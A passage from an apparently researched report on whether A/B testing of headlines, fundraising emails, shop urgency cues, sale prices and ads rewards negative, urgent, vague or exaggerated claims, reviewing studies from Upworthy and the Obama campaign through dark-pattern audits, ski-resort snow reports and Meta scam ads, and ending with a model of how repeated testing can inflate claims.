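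None of these studies reports whether Upworthy's headlines became more negative between 2013 and 2015. Someone could find out from the archive, which records when the staff created each package. The faulty randomization would not affect this count, because the number of negative words doesn't depend on who saw the headlines. Robertson and colleagues do report that positive words were slightly more common than negative ones overall, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%.

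They also found that CTR fell sharply over the period. Headlines published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click, while wording one standard deviation more negative raised the odds by only 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that readers were getting used to the style. Changes in the audience or the page layout could also have contributed. Upworthy later wrote that its headline style lost its novelty around 2014 and that people would no longer click on those headlines in the same way.

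Any change in the effect of particular wording is harder to study, because the middle of the record includes half a year of unreliable tests. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) uses the archive to study how tested content spreads, and *TEA-Time* (2026) uses it to study how far a test result still holds at a later date. *TEA-Time* excludes data from before January 11, 2014, so it doesn't cover the site's rise.

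The Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, a summary of research by Pietro Nickl, describes better evidence of a drift, from a comparison of headlines from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia, along with some 30 million others from various countries. Over time, the headlines became more like Upworthy's on most of the measures used. But outlets could have copied a successful rival, or adapted to social media, without testing anything. In 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized for the site's influence, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and Facebook later changed its ranking to show fewer headlines in this style. To attribute the drift to testing, a researcher would need to show that outlets that tested their headlines changed more than similar outlets that didn't.

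### Were the winning headlines misleading?

A headline can be negative without being misleading. Upworthy tested two headlines on the end of Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. A cheerful one began with "WOW" and said that the Supreme Court had made millions of people very happy. A scornful one said that people would look back in ten years and be embarrassed that "it even existed". Both are fair things to say about the story. For a sad story, a negative headline may well be more accurate than a positive one.

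*How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* notes that people use "clickbait" both for a certain style and for whatever attracts the most clicks. In the second sense, click tests favor clickbait by definition, whether or not the winning headlines are honest.

Eli Pariser, another Upworthy co-founder, told NPR (2017) that one of the site's headlines was bad and misleading. It began "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind", and it led to a video about the American health care system. The headline's main fault is that it hides the video's subject, so a fact-checker would find little to correct. This one example can't show how common such headlines were, or whether they beat more honest ones.

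The archive alone can't show whether winning headlines misled readers more often than losing ones. It has the headlines and often the story's opening sentence, but not the full article or video, or any record of what readers thought after clicking. A researcher would have to recover the original stories, show them to people, and test whether the headlines had misled them. The Upworthy Research Archive team has collected extra material from Upworthy's site and the Internet Archive, but only for some of the tests.

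## Why did urgency spread through fundraising email and online shops?

Upworthy counted clicks, so a headline that disappointed its readers could still win. Fundraisers can count money instead, as Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign did on a very large scale. Its staff later talked openly about the results. These results only partly support the obvious explanation for why deadlines and alarming appeals are now familiar in political email, which is that campaigns tested them and they won.

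### How the Obama campaign tested its emails

Early in the campaign, the average online donation was half what it had been in 2008, according to *What Drives Action Online?* (Showalter, 2013). Amelia Showalter directed the campaign's digital analytics, and her team tested nearly every email. Writers usually produced four drafts, and sometimes six, each with three subject lines, for up to 18 versions. The campaign sent these to small groups that together made up about 20% of its list, waited an hour, and sent the winner to everyone else.

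In the webinar *Email Optimization* (Burstein and Showalter), Showalter said the team looked at opens and clicks but chose winners by donations. The team eventually stopped testing on people who had never donated, because they usually responded too slowly to affect the decision.

Her slides give the results for all 18 versions of one email. The table shows seven of them.

| Draft | Subject line | Donors | Money |
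|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The recipient's first name | 514 | $34,308 |
| 4 | Hey | 444 | $25,643 |
| 6 | Hey | 363 | $25,689 |
| 6 | Midnight deadline | 352 | $23,244 |
| 5 | There won't be many more of these deadlines | 273 | $22,405 |
| 2 | My opponent | 246 | $13,795 |
| 2 | You decide | 222 | $27,185 |
| | Average of all 18 versions | 322 | $22,594 |

The choice of draft made a large difference. Draft 4 brought in 1,327 donors across its three subject lines and draft 2 brought in 768, far too large a gap to be chance if the groups were the same size. The campaign tried "Hey" on all six drafts, and that subject line drew about 13% more donors than the others on average. The amount raised was a noisier measure than the number of donors, because a few large gifts could change the ranking. "You decide" had the fewest donors of all 18 versions but raised the third-largest sum.

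The two subject lines that mention a deadline raised about the average amount. Two lines from one email can't show that deadlines never helped, but they are no evidence that urgency was the campaign's best tool. The most successful lines looked like messages from a friend. According to MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing*, the email director, Toby Fallsgraff, wanted it to be plausible that the campaign manager had sat down and "pounded out an email". Fallsgraff actually had about 20 people working on email. The clothing firm that Hopkins described had used its motherly letter-writer in much the same way.

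The one-hour wait could still have favored urgency. Suppose a plain email brings 300 gifts in the first hour and 200 more over the next day, while an email with a deadline brings 350 in the first hour and only 50 more over the next day. The campaign would choose the email with the deadline and end up with 100 fewer gifts. Showalter's slides don't compare the versions' later donations, so they don't show whether this happened.

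### "I will be outspent"

The campaign's most famous subject line, "I will be outspent", went out in June 2012. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that it beat 17 other variants and raised more than $2.6 million. *Crunching data in the campaign cave* (Leddy, 2013) reports that the campaign had forecast $2.5 million for it and $545,000 for "Thankful every day". The weakest line may have done even worse, since Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails* puts it below $500,000.

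A version that wins a test mostly by luck should do worse when sent to the full list. This one slightly beat its forecast, so most of its lead was probably real.

"I will be outspent" gives supporters something to worry about, though it sets no deadline. Michelangelo D'Agostino, who built the forecasting model, told a Harvard audience that lines that played on supporters' anxieties, such as this one and "Some scary numbers", had done better than hopeful or grateful ones.

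The subject line also made a stronger claim than the email. The email said that Obama would be outspent "if things continue as they have so far", but the subject line dropped that condition. The email also warned that the campaign could not be outspent 10 to 1 and still win. Alter (2013), in *Annoying Emails Work Way Better Than You'd Think*, calls this warning "a classic bit of hype", because the campaign did not expect to fall as far short as it hinted. The campaign eventually raised more than a billion dollars.

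In the test, an alarming subject line raised far more money than a thankful one. The test doesn't show that the 10-to-1 warning helped, though. MediaPost reports that the same message raised half as much under a different subject line, so at least one losing version probably contained the warning too.

The emails could become alarming without anyone planning it, because the staff only had to write a range of appeals and send whichever raised the most. They regularly bet on which versions would win, and Showalter told Bloomberg Businessweek that they were "so bad at predicting" the winners that it convinced them to keep testing.

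### Why winning tricks wore off

The team tried prettier emails, which failed, so it tried uglier ones. Bright yellow highlighting raised more money. Mild swearing, as in "Hell yes, I like Obamacare", usually won too. But both effects faded, and Showalter said the team "had to go back and retest".

The team checked the highlighting result with an experiment. Staff worried that people would soon ignore the highlighting or find it irritating, so they divided recipients into eight groups and followed them through three consecutive emails. Eight groups are exactly enough to cover every sequence of highlighted and plain emails, which would let the team compare people seeing the highlighting for the first time with people who had seen it before, on the same day and in the same email. Showalter reports that novelty was a factor, though her slides don't show how quickly the effect shrank.

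"Hey" lasted much longer. Fallsgraff called it probably the best subject line over the whole campaign. This may be because people get "Hey" from their friends all the time, so it never depended on being unusual.

When a trick becomes less effective, the sender can replace it with something different or with more of the same. The Obama team kept a mix of styles in its tests in case things changed, and Fallsgraff said the team's one guiding principle was "being different and standing out".

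Donald Trump's 2020 campaign used match offers, which promise that someone else will add to each gift. Blue State, an agency that works on fundraising for nonprofits, found that these offers grew from 200% earlier in the year to 1,000% just before the election, and that they appeared in 91% of the campaign's appeals in October. Blue State thinks the offers grew because supporters had stopped responding to smaller ones, and that the matches were almost certainly not real, given campaign finance law.

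That explanation is plausible, but Blue State was watching from outside and had no access to the campaign's tests. The offers may also have grown because the election was near. If Blue State is right, a small exaggeration can grow into a large one without any single test favoring a large jump, because each new offer only has to beat the last one, which people have already started to ignore.

### What did sending more email cost?

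The Obama campaign sent more than four hundred fundraising emails, by Alter's count. It decided to send so many after what Showalter calls the "More Email Experiment", in which it sent extra emails to a group of supporters and tracked their donations over time. The extra emails raised more money, and Showalter estimates that they were worth $20 million to $30 million to the campaign. Fallsgraff told Bloomberg Businessweek that "the data didn't show any negative consequences to sending more".

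However, Burstein and Showalter's webinar reports that more people unsubscribed, though not disproportionately. In another test, on about 2.3 million recipients, between 0.014% and 0.020% unsubscribed, depending on how the email worded the option. At 0.018% per email, someone who received four hundred emails would have about a 7% chance of leaving the list. That is a small loss for a campaign about to end, but it would matter more to a charity that hopes to write to the same people for twenty years.

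Showalter said unsubscribes mattered less to the Obama campaign than to other organizations because it was "a finite venture" that would end whichever way the election went. Alter adds that the campaign expected annoyed supporters to vote for Obama anyway.

The experiment also missed anyone who stayed on the list but stopped reading or believing the emails. Deleting an email takes less effort than unsubscribing. Fallsgraff nevertheless treated continued donations as a kind of consent. According to MediaPost, he told people who complained, "you guys said this was fine with you". But the people who complained may not have been the ones who donated.

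Some of the damage may have fallen on other senders. Blue State points out that keen supporters are on several lists, and when they tire of the emails they tire of fundraising emails in general. If an aggressive campaign makes a supporter ignore a local charity's next appeal, the campaign's own test can't detect it. Every sender could then correctly find that sending more email raises more money, even as their combined volume makes email less useful to all of them. This is an informed worry, but Blue State noted after the 2020 election that no one had yet studied the effects of burning out activists.

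### How common were these tactics by 2020?

Other campaigns noticed Obama's success. Good Morning America quoted a consultant who said his style had "become the thing to mimic", and Michigan Public (2015) reported that most political operations were testing their appeals before sending them. But the urgent style did not start with Obama's emails. Twelve days before the 2012 election, the Senate Democrats' campaign committee was already announcing a 36-hour deadline and a 3-to-1 match in an email that ProPublica collected.

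*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), the largest study of the genre, draws on more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 US election cycle. It measures six tactics for getting people to open an email.

The first group of tactics actively deceives people through how an email appears in the inbox. For example, a sender can format the "from" field so that the message looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The researchers call these tactics dark patterns, designs that steer, pressure or trick people into choices they might not make if fully informed. The median active sender used at least one of them in 5% of its emails.

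The second group of tactics, which includes sensational clickbait, arouses curiosity or pressures people to open the email without directly deceiving them. The median active sender used these tactics 37% of the time. Blue State's summary of the research lists deadlines as one example of a manipulative tactic.

Many people quote a different figure, that the median sender used manipulative tactics 43% of the time. It comes from an earlier version of the study by Mathur, Wang and colleagues, based on about 100,000 emails. The figure combines all six tactics, so a reader who sees only that number could easily think outright deception was much more common than it was. But the six tactics concern only how senders got people to open an email. The researchers warn that opening it could expose people to further deception, such as misleading claims about matched donations.

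The study also shows that senders ran A/B tests. The researchers signed up from different places in the US, so they could see when senders were testing different versions. Organizations that used these tactics could therefore often measure how well they worked. But the study has no donation figures, and a sender can use a tactic because it won a test, because a rival uses it, or because a consultant recommended it. Some deadlines also have an ordinary explanation, since campaigns must report their fundraising totals on fixed dates.

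The law professor Strahilevitz (2022) notes in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* that widespread use of a dark pattern suggests it works but does not prove it. That evidence may be weaker than usual for political email. If a style works partly because it stands out, campaigns that copy it late will get less from it than the first one did. Even so, MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026) found that urgent appeals were widespread again before the midterm elections.

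### Countdown timers and low-stock notices

In online shops, unlike in political email, an outsider can sometimes check whether an urgency cue is true. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites, put products in the cart and tried to reach the checkout. The researchers then grouped the text it had collected and read through the groups, looking for dark patterns.

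"Dark Patterns at Scale," a 2019 study that used a program to search about 11,000 shopping sites, found 393 countdown timers on 361 sites and 632 low-stock notices on 581 sites. That is about 3% and 5% of the sites, so most shops used neither, at least on the pages the program reached. Popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns of some kind.

To find false timers, the program returned every four hours for five days, and the researchers joined its screenshots into videos to see what happened when each timer ran out. They counted a timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer was still available after it reached zero. By that standard, 157 timers (40%) were deceptive. On one site, for example, the offer was still available after a 60-minute countdown ended.

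Only 17 of the low-stock notices, or about 3%, turned out to be false. Sixteen of those shops lowered the number on a fixed schedule, and the other picked a random number each time the page loaded. The remaining 97% were not necessarily true, because an outsider can check whether an offer continues after its timer runs out but can't check a shop's stock. Mathur and colleagues set aside every notice whose number stayed the same between visits, so they would not have counted a shop that always falsely displayed "only 3 left".

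Many shops got this material from other companies. The researchers identified 22 outside companies that supplied pop-up messages about other customers' purchases, and found their software on 1,066 of the shopping sites. More than half of these companies also offered urgency or scarcity features. One had a page headed "Fake it till you make it", which explained how to create fake orders. Eight of the 17 shops with false stock numbers used ready-made code from other firms.

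Urgency can spread this way with very little testing. A small shop can install a timer in minutes, even if it has too little traffic to tell whether the timer helps. If the supplier tested the timer at all, it probably did so on shops with different products and customers.

### Do pressure designs raise sign-ups?

The best evidence that dark patterns work comes from two experiments that Strahilevitz ran with Jamie Luguri on large samples of American adults. In the first, people filled in a privacy survey. The researchers then told them they had been signed up for a data protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. They could accept or decline the plan. It did not exist, and the researchers told them so at the end.

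When people had a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11% accepted. A mild design marked "accept" as recommended and replaced "decline" with "other options", which led to a second screen where people had to say they did not want to protect their data. With this design, 26% accepted. An aggressive design added several more screens before people could refuse, and 42% accepted. Some people quit the survey instead, and counting them all as refusals lowers the figures for the mild and aggressive designs to 25% and 37%.

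The ten-second countdown in the aggressive version was meant to delay people who wanted to refuse, so it did not directly test urgency. The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested it by telling one group that they must "ACT FAST" because only three trial memberships were left and the offer would expire in 60 seconds. This message did not significantly raise sign-ups.

Confusing people worked much better. Half the participants had to answer whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan, and 33.4% of them said yes, which counted as accepting it. When asked afterwards, only half of these people knew they had accepted.

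Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 made no significant difference to how many people accepted. But the first month was free, and nearly three-quarters of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. The South African loan experiment is a more convincing comparison of wording and price, because the price applied to everyone who borrowed.

A company that watched only for complaints would have found little wrong with the milder designs. In the first experiment, about 6% of people expressed anger at either the plain choice or the mild design, compared with 13% at the aggressive one. People who accepted the plan under the mild design were in no worse a mood than those who accepted it in the plain version. But some customers who don't realize they have bought something will complain only when they see the first charge, and a test that ends at sign-up will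 miss those complaints.

The designs had a larger effect on people with less education. In the second experiment, they raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no education beyond high school, but only from 17.8% to 22% among people with a university degree. An overall sign-up rate would not show that the extra sign-ups came mostly from less educated people.

Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) got a different result for urgency. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, they asked people to imagine buying a product, and every dark pattern they tested made participants more inclined to buy on impulse. Their participants were not spending money, whereas Strahilevitz's believed they could be charged. But Strahilevitz interrupted a survey to offer people a plan they had not asked for, and a warning that something is about to run out may matter more to a shopper who already wants it.

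The evidence that urgency raises response is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests, and the deadlines in the South African loan letters seem to have had the opposite effect. Some shops have presumably run good tests of their timers and kept the results private. Others may be running false countdowns that don't increase their sales.

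## Did testing reward false claims, or only livelier ones?

Most of the tested wording described so far was lively, vague or pushy but not untrue, although a countdown that restarts when it reaches zero is plainly false. To find out whether false claims are profitable, researchers need a market where they can compare sellers' claims with an independent record. Ski resorts are one of the few good cases, because each resort announces how much snow fell overnight and government agencies estimate the same thing.

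### Extra snow at weekends

Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, collected 56,402 snow reports from 437 resorts in the United States and Canada, covering four winters from 2004 to 2008. On average, the resorts reported 1.40 inches of new snow a day. A government model estimated 1.22 inches at the resorts' precise locations, and nearby weather stations recorded 1.08.

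That gap could have an honest explanation, since people build ski resorts where it snows most. So the two economists compared weekends with weekdays. Snow falls about equally on every day of the week, but far more skiers are free to choose a resort on a Saturday. Resorts reported 0.24 inches more snow on weekend days, about a fifth more than on weekdays. The government model showed a weekend difference of only 0.07 inches, which could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for it left an unexplained difference of about 0.17 inches.

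Many resorts reported accurately. Zinman and Zitzewitz estimate that perhaps 10 to 15% overstated weekend snow by half an inch or more. Some of the excess probably came from rounding, because resorts nearly always reported whole inches and were more likely to round a trace of snow up to one inch at weekends. A marketing department could also have misled people with real measurements, by reporting mid-mountain snow during the week and summit snow at weekends.

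Resorts seemed to exaggerate more when they had more to gain. The weekend excess was about 0.14 inches larger at resorts with expert slopes, whose customers care most about fresh snow. It was larger by a similar amount at resorts without a money-back guarantee. Both differences are only weakly significant.

A resort posts one report for everyone, so it can't compare two versions. Resorts could therefore exaggerate, and exaggerate more on days when it might be profitable, without anything like a split-run test.

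A test might even have discouraged false claims. In an earlier version of the paper, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012) also examined visits to the resorts' websites. Across the whole week, each extra inch a resort reported went with 61% more visits. At weekends, extra reported inches brought no detectable increase, although skiers still responded to the snow the government recorded. Skiers had apparently learned to distrust weekend reports. But website visits are not ticket sales, and Zinman and Zitzewitz concede in the published version that they cannot measure how demand responded.

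In January 2009 the website Skireport.com began letting skiers post their own reports through its iPhone app, often from the chairlift. These were displayed below the resort's official snowfall figure. One skier wrote that Jackson Hole had not received 15 inches that day but "more like 0". To see whether this changed the resorts' behavior, Zinman and Zitzewitz compared resorts with good iPhone reception to the rest, counting reception as good if skiers had posted at least ten reports about things other than snow quality.

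In Zinman and Zitzewitz's *Online Appendix for "Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?"*, the estimated weekend excess fell by 0.17 to 0.24 inches at resorts with good reception relative to the others, which is about the size of the original effect. But it grew by 0.21 to 0.25 inches at resorts with poor reception, so exaggeration may have increased where skiers couldn't easily report and stayed level where they could. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* calls the phone results "merely suggestive" and notes that other technology, such as slopeside webcams, was arriving at about the same time.

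### Discounts from prices nobody paid

An outsider can also check a shop's "was" price against a record of what the shop charged. *Essays on Price Discrimination* (Ngwe, 2014) uses five years of sales records from a large American fashion company. The company's outlet stores sold some goods that had earlier been offered at full price in its main shops, and others that were made only for the outlets, with "original" prices that the company had never charged. On average, these outlet-only goods had an original price of $309 and sold for $123.

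Ngwe found that among products with the same selling price and similar features, those with higher original prices sold better. The effect was larger when the original price was genuine, but still substantial when the company had made it up. However, each product had only one original price, so Ngwe could not compare sales of the same product at different original prices. If the company gave higher original prices to its more attractive designs, some of the extra sales came from the designs.

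An experiment can avoid this problem. Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe (2023), in *Competition and the Regulation of Fictitious Pricing*, studied why false comparison prices have spread. Stone, in *How to Protect Consumers from Deceptive Comparison Pricing*, describes their test on 900 people, whose choices affected their earnings. Adding a higher "regular price" to a sale price made people significantly more likely to buy. When the offer also gave the price the seller most often charged, the effect went away.

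The researchers' example is a sofa with a regular price of $1,399 and a sale price of $599. In the previous three months, the shop had charged $1,399 for two weeks and $599 for the other ten. The regular price is real, because customers could have paid it, but the offer misleads by leaving out how rarely the shop charged it.

Some Amazon sellers misled shoppers by raising a product's price while making it look discounted. Sungsik Park, Man Xie and Jinhong Xie collected nearly half a million prices for more than 1,700 vacuum cleaners in 2016 and 2017. According to the University of Florida's *Score a discount on Amazon?* (2022), when a seller added a list price to a product page, the selling price rose at the same time in 28% of cases. Shoppers saw an apparent discount but paid, on average, 23% more than they would have a day earlier. A few days later, the seller lowered the selling price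 and removed the list price.

These products gained a 15% advantage in sales rank despite costing more. But sellers chose when to do this and may have picked days when they expected strong demand. The practice was less common for other products, ranging from 3% of cases for books to just over 13% for blenders, cameras and drones.

*The Psychology Behind ‘Sale’ Signs*, from the convenience-store trade association NACS, describes an experiment by MIT researchers on 200 products in 18 stores of one chain. The stores cut the price of some products by 12% without announcing it, and sales of those products rose by just over 17%. Other products got a red and yellow "LOW PRICE" sticker with no change in price, and their sales rose by 3.4%.

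The real discount cut prices by 12% and raised unit sales by 17%, so revenue rose by only about 3%. The sticker raised revenue by about as much while selling far fewer extra units, so the stores had less extra stock to buy. A chain would therefore keep the discount if it judged the test by units sold, but probably the sticker if it judged by profit. The sticker's claim, "LOW PRICE", is too vague to call false, but it gave customers no new information.

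Stores can overuse these signs. *Are Sale Signs Less Effective When More Products Have Them?* uses a field study in a women's clothing catalog, along with other sales data. It found that each sign raised demand less when more products had one, and that total sales in a category were highest when only some products did. A retailer that tested one product at a time could find that every sign worked and end up putting one on every product. Measuring sales across the whole category would show when adding more signs starts to reduce total sales.

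### Misleading ads on news sites

Audits of online advertising cover many more products, but the auditors can rarely check each claim. For *Bad News*, Zeng, Kohno and Roesner used a program in January 2020 to visit about 6,500 mainstream news sites and 1,055 sites known for misinformation. The program found 55,045 visible ads and clicked on them to record where they led. The researchers then examined 5,414 ads from 300 of the sites by hand. More than half had not loaded or were hidden behind something else, which left 2,419 to sort.

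The researchers labeled 1,078 of these ads, or 45%, as problematic. Most were native ads, which look like links to further articles on the same site. Of the native ads, 87% were problematic, compared with 17% of display ads (17% is calculated from the researchers' counts, but their text gives 20%). Display ads failed to load more often than native ads, so the 45% is probably too high. If the missing ads resembled the ones that loaded, the share would be nearer 36%.

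"Problematic" covers much more than false claims. The label included ads for supplements and investment pitches, but 44% of the problematic ads led to low-quality articles and slideshows or to pages of sponsored search results, which may waste a reader's time without making false claims. In a later survey, *What Makes a “Bad” Ad?* (Zeng, Kohno and Roesner, 2021), 1,000 people labeled 500 ads. They judged many to be clickbait, untrustworthy or distasteful, but those ratings don't show whether the ads' claims were false.

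Political ads around the 2020 US election had a similar mix. Zeng, Wei and colleagues found ads that looked like opinion polls, used inflammatory wording and appeared to exist mainly to collect email addresses, but they found little explicit misinformation about how to vote. Advertisers seem to have followed the letter of the platforms' rules while misleading people about the ads' purpose.

Native ads get more clicks than display ads, with click-through rates of about 0.2% and 0.05% in earlier work that Zeng and colleagues cite. But people often mistake native ads for articles, so this gap doesn't show that deceptive wording gets more clicks than honest wording in the same format. Publishers also had a financial reason to run these ads, which tended to pay them more than standard banners, according to Nieman Lab's *Recommended content widgets still have major disclosure and clickbait problems*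 (2016). In the 2020 audit, researchers found at least one problematic ad on between a third and just over half of the sites with ads.

### Ad auctions and scams

On large platforms, an advertiser no longer has to run the test. The platform predicts how likely each user is to respond to each ad and uses that prediction to choose which ad to show. In a simple version, advertisers bid an amount per click, and the platform multiplies each bid by the ad's predicted click-through rate.

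Suppose a shoe shop bids $1.00 per click and 0.5% of the people who see its ad click on it. A fraudulent shop advertises the same shoes at 80% off, bids $0.80, and gets clicks from 1%. For every 1,000 displays, the platform expects $5 from the honest shop and $8 from the fraudulent one, so it shows the fraudulent ad. The impossible offer attracts more clicks, and the fraudster can also afford a high bid because he never has to supply any shoes.

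Meta's internal documents give some idea of how large this problem can become. Reuters reported on them in November 2025 in a story by Jeff Horwitz, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. According to the documents, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the system selects ads to match users' interests.

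Here the system selects ads for one person based on that person's responses. It treats a click as a sign of interest, so people who fall for one scam may be shown others. But the documents Reuters described don't include a comparison of click rates for scam ads and honest ones, so they aren't enough to show that scams win auctions because they are more persuasive.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected scammers more to win an auction. In the shoe example, counting the fraudster's bid at half its value would cut the expected $8 to $4 and let the honest shop win. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that tests of these penalties showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

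Stone said that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

Many misleading ads did not break Meta's rules. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included offers of 80% off a designer brand and promotions for fake concert tickets.

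A second Reuters story, from December 2025, shows how much enforcement mattered. Scams and other banned ads made up about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China before a special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts. Meta probably kept ranking ads by predicted response throughout, and if so, the ranking alone can't explain these changes.

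### Was testing the cause?

People exaggerated in advertisements long before anyone traced replies to particular advertisements. Eighteenth-century newspapers carried notices for patent medicines that claimed to cure long lists of unrelated diseases. In 1759 Samuel Johnson complained about such advertising in his *Idler* essays and called "large promise" its soul. Sellers could see whether sales rose after a notice appeared, but they could tell without a controlled comparison that sick people wanted a cure.

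So exaggeration can come from incentives alone. Testing might still have made it worse, but an association between tested advertising and false claims has at least two other explanations.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Testing selects false claims | False versions beat accurate ones in a seller's own tests, and the seller's claims become less accurate after it starts testing |
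| Dishonest sellers favor direct response | Sellers who test make more false claims, but they were already making them before they tested |
| Competition forces it | Sellers exaggerate more after a rival arrives or starts exaggerating, whether or not they test |

The pricing studies support part of the first explanation. If a false "regular price" makes people more likely to buy, a shop that tests one and counts sales will tend to keep it. The studies don't show how often shops found their false prices this way, since managers could have copied them from another shop.

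The second explanation fits outright fraud well. A fraudster doesn't need satisfied customers or a good reputation, so an ad that gets strangers to pay at once suits him. He would be dishonest whether or not he tested his ads. But the explanation doesn't account for the ski resorts that exaggerated, because resorts stay in one place, depend on repeat visits and serve customers who can see the snow for themselves.

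The US Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing its rules on false comparison prices about fifty years ago, partly because it expected competition to eliminate such prices. Staelin and colleagues point out that they spread instead. An investigation of 25 major retailers, quoted in Mendoza College of Business' *Disclosing ‘true normal price’ recommended to protect consumers from deceptive pricing*, found that most stores' sale prices were "bogus discounts". Staelin and colleagues argue that competition encourages the practice, because a shop that seems to offer bargains can avoid competing on its actual prices. But enforcement stopped and online shopping arrived during the same decades, so we can't isolate the effect of competition from this history. Zinman and Zitzewitz's evidence on whether resorts with more rivals exaggerated more was inconclusive.

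More than one explanation can be right at once. For example, a shop may write a false claim because of competition and then keep the claim because it tested well.

A platform could separate these explanations by giving small shops a testing tool in random order. Researchers would check the shops' "was" prices against price records before and after each shop got the tool. The random order would remove any difference that exists because dishonest sellers prefer to test. If competition is responsible, prices should become less honest among shops with and without the tool, as rivals copy each other. Only selection by testing should cause an extra decline among the shops with the tool, and the tool's records would show whether false versions had beaten accurate ones. No one appears to have published a study like this.

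### How strong is the evidence for each trait?

The evidence that response tests reward a trait is strongest for tone. In thousands of randomized headline tests, headlines with negative words won slightly more often, although each word had only a tiny effect.

Omission comes second. Both the Upworthy tests and the 900-person pricing experiment support it, although headlines that were too vague lost clicks.

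The evidence on pressure is mixed. Urgency cues worked on people imagining a purchase, but not in the more realistic sign-up and loan experiments.

The evidence that testing rewarded falsehood is the weakest. False comparison prices probably do raise sales, but they are only one kind of false claim, and the best field evidence on them doesn't come from randomized tests. None of these studies tested a large number of false claims against accurate ones and counted which won, and none measured whether sellers became less truthful after they began testing.

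## Why would selection by response favor exaggeration, and when would it not?

A copy test changes the words but not the product, so no version can win by selling a better product. If a soap maker mails eighteen letters about the same soap, the winner may be the clearest one, the one with the most attractive benefit, or the one that promises more than the soap delivers.

A product has only so many real benefits. Once a letter describes the most popular one in plain words, its writers have few true claims left to test, but they can always make the promise bigger. Later rounds of testing may therefore favor exaggeration more than early ones, unless the writers find something harmless to improve, such as the photograph.

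Advertisers can escape this limit by testing the offer along with the words. The free week with a sewing-machine motor that Hopkins described gave buyers something real. Occasionally, a successful claim also leads manufacturers to change their products. *Regulation of Information and Advertising* (Rubin, 2008) recounts how Kellogg and the US National Cancer Institute began advertising the health benefits of fiber in 1984 to sell All-Bran cereal. Manufacturers then developed more high-fiber brands, but changing a recipe takes much longer than a single copy test.

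### How far can one test move the message?

If someone scores every draft of a letter for exaggeration, the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. About two-thirds of the drafts lie within one standard deviation of the average if the scores follow a bell curve. The number of replies to each draft also varies, and the standard deviation measures that spread too.

The Obama campaign tested up to 18 versions of an email. On average, the best of 18 lies about 1.82 standard deviations above the mean in response. Now suppose that exaggeration and response have a correlation of 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A draft that is one standard deviation above average in response will then typically be 0.3 standard deviations above average in exaggeration. For the winner, this gives

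1.82 × 0.3 ≈ 0.55

On average, the winner is therefore about 0.55 standard deviations more exaggerated than the average draft, but in nearly three tests out of ten it would be less exaggerated.

Testing more versions at once increases the effect, but with diminishing returns. The table gives both quantities in standard deviations above the average draft.

| Versions tested | Winner's response | Winner's exaggeration |
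|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 18 | 1.82 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

Repeating the test can have a much larger effect. Suppose a device cuts a car's fuel use by 10%. The writers aren't sure of the figure, so the claims in their 18 drafts vary around an average of 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The winner will typically claim about 12.2%. If the writers make that draft the new control and write 18 variations around it, with the same spread, the next winner will typically claim 14.4%. After five rounds the claim reaches about 21%, and after ten about 32%. Breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how quickly a herd changes when they breed only from the best milkers.

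The writers could be equally likely to strengthen or weaken the claim each time, and the drift would come entirely from which letters they kept.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the real figure could be much smaller. Gligorić and colleagues' results for Upworthy imply a correlation of only about 0.06 between negative words and clicks. At that strength, the most-clicked of 18 headlines would be about 0.1 standard deviations more negative than average. No one has published a comparable figure for exaggeration.

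A test can select exaggeration even if readers don't prefer it. Suppose readers are indifferent to exaggeration but prefer short messages, and writers shorten messages by cutting qualifications. If brevity has a correlation of 0.5 with response and 0.6 with exaggeration, then exaggeration will have a correlation of 0.3 with response (0.5 × 0.6). The subject line "I will be outspent" may be an example, since the condition it dropped would have made it longer.

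### What slows the drift?

The fuel example assumes that writers keep producing new variation, that a bigger claim always attracts more people, and that luck doesn't affect the results. None of these assumptions fully holds in real tests.

Selection can only act on differences between drafts. If a lawyer makes every draft use the same figure, the test can't raise it. Writers may also grow reluctant to exaggerate further. If the spread of claims halves after each round, the fuel claim levels off at about 14.4%. If the writers start again from the facts each time, as Upworthy's did with each new story, every winner may be somewhat exaggerated without the exaggeration building up.

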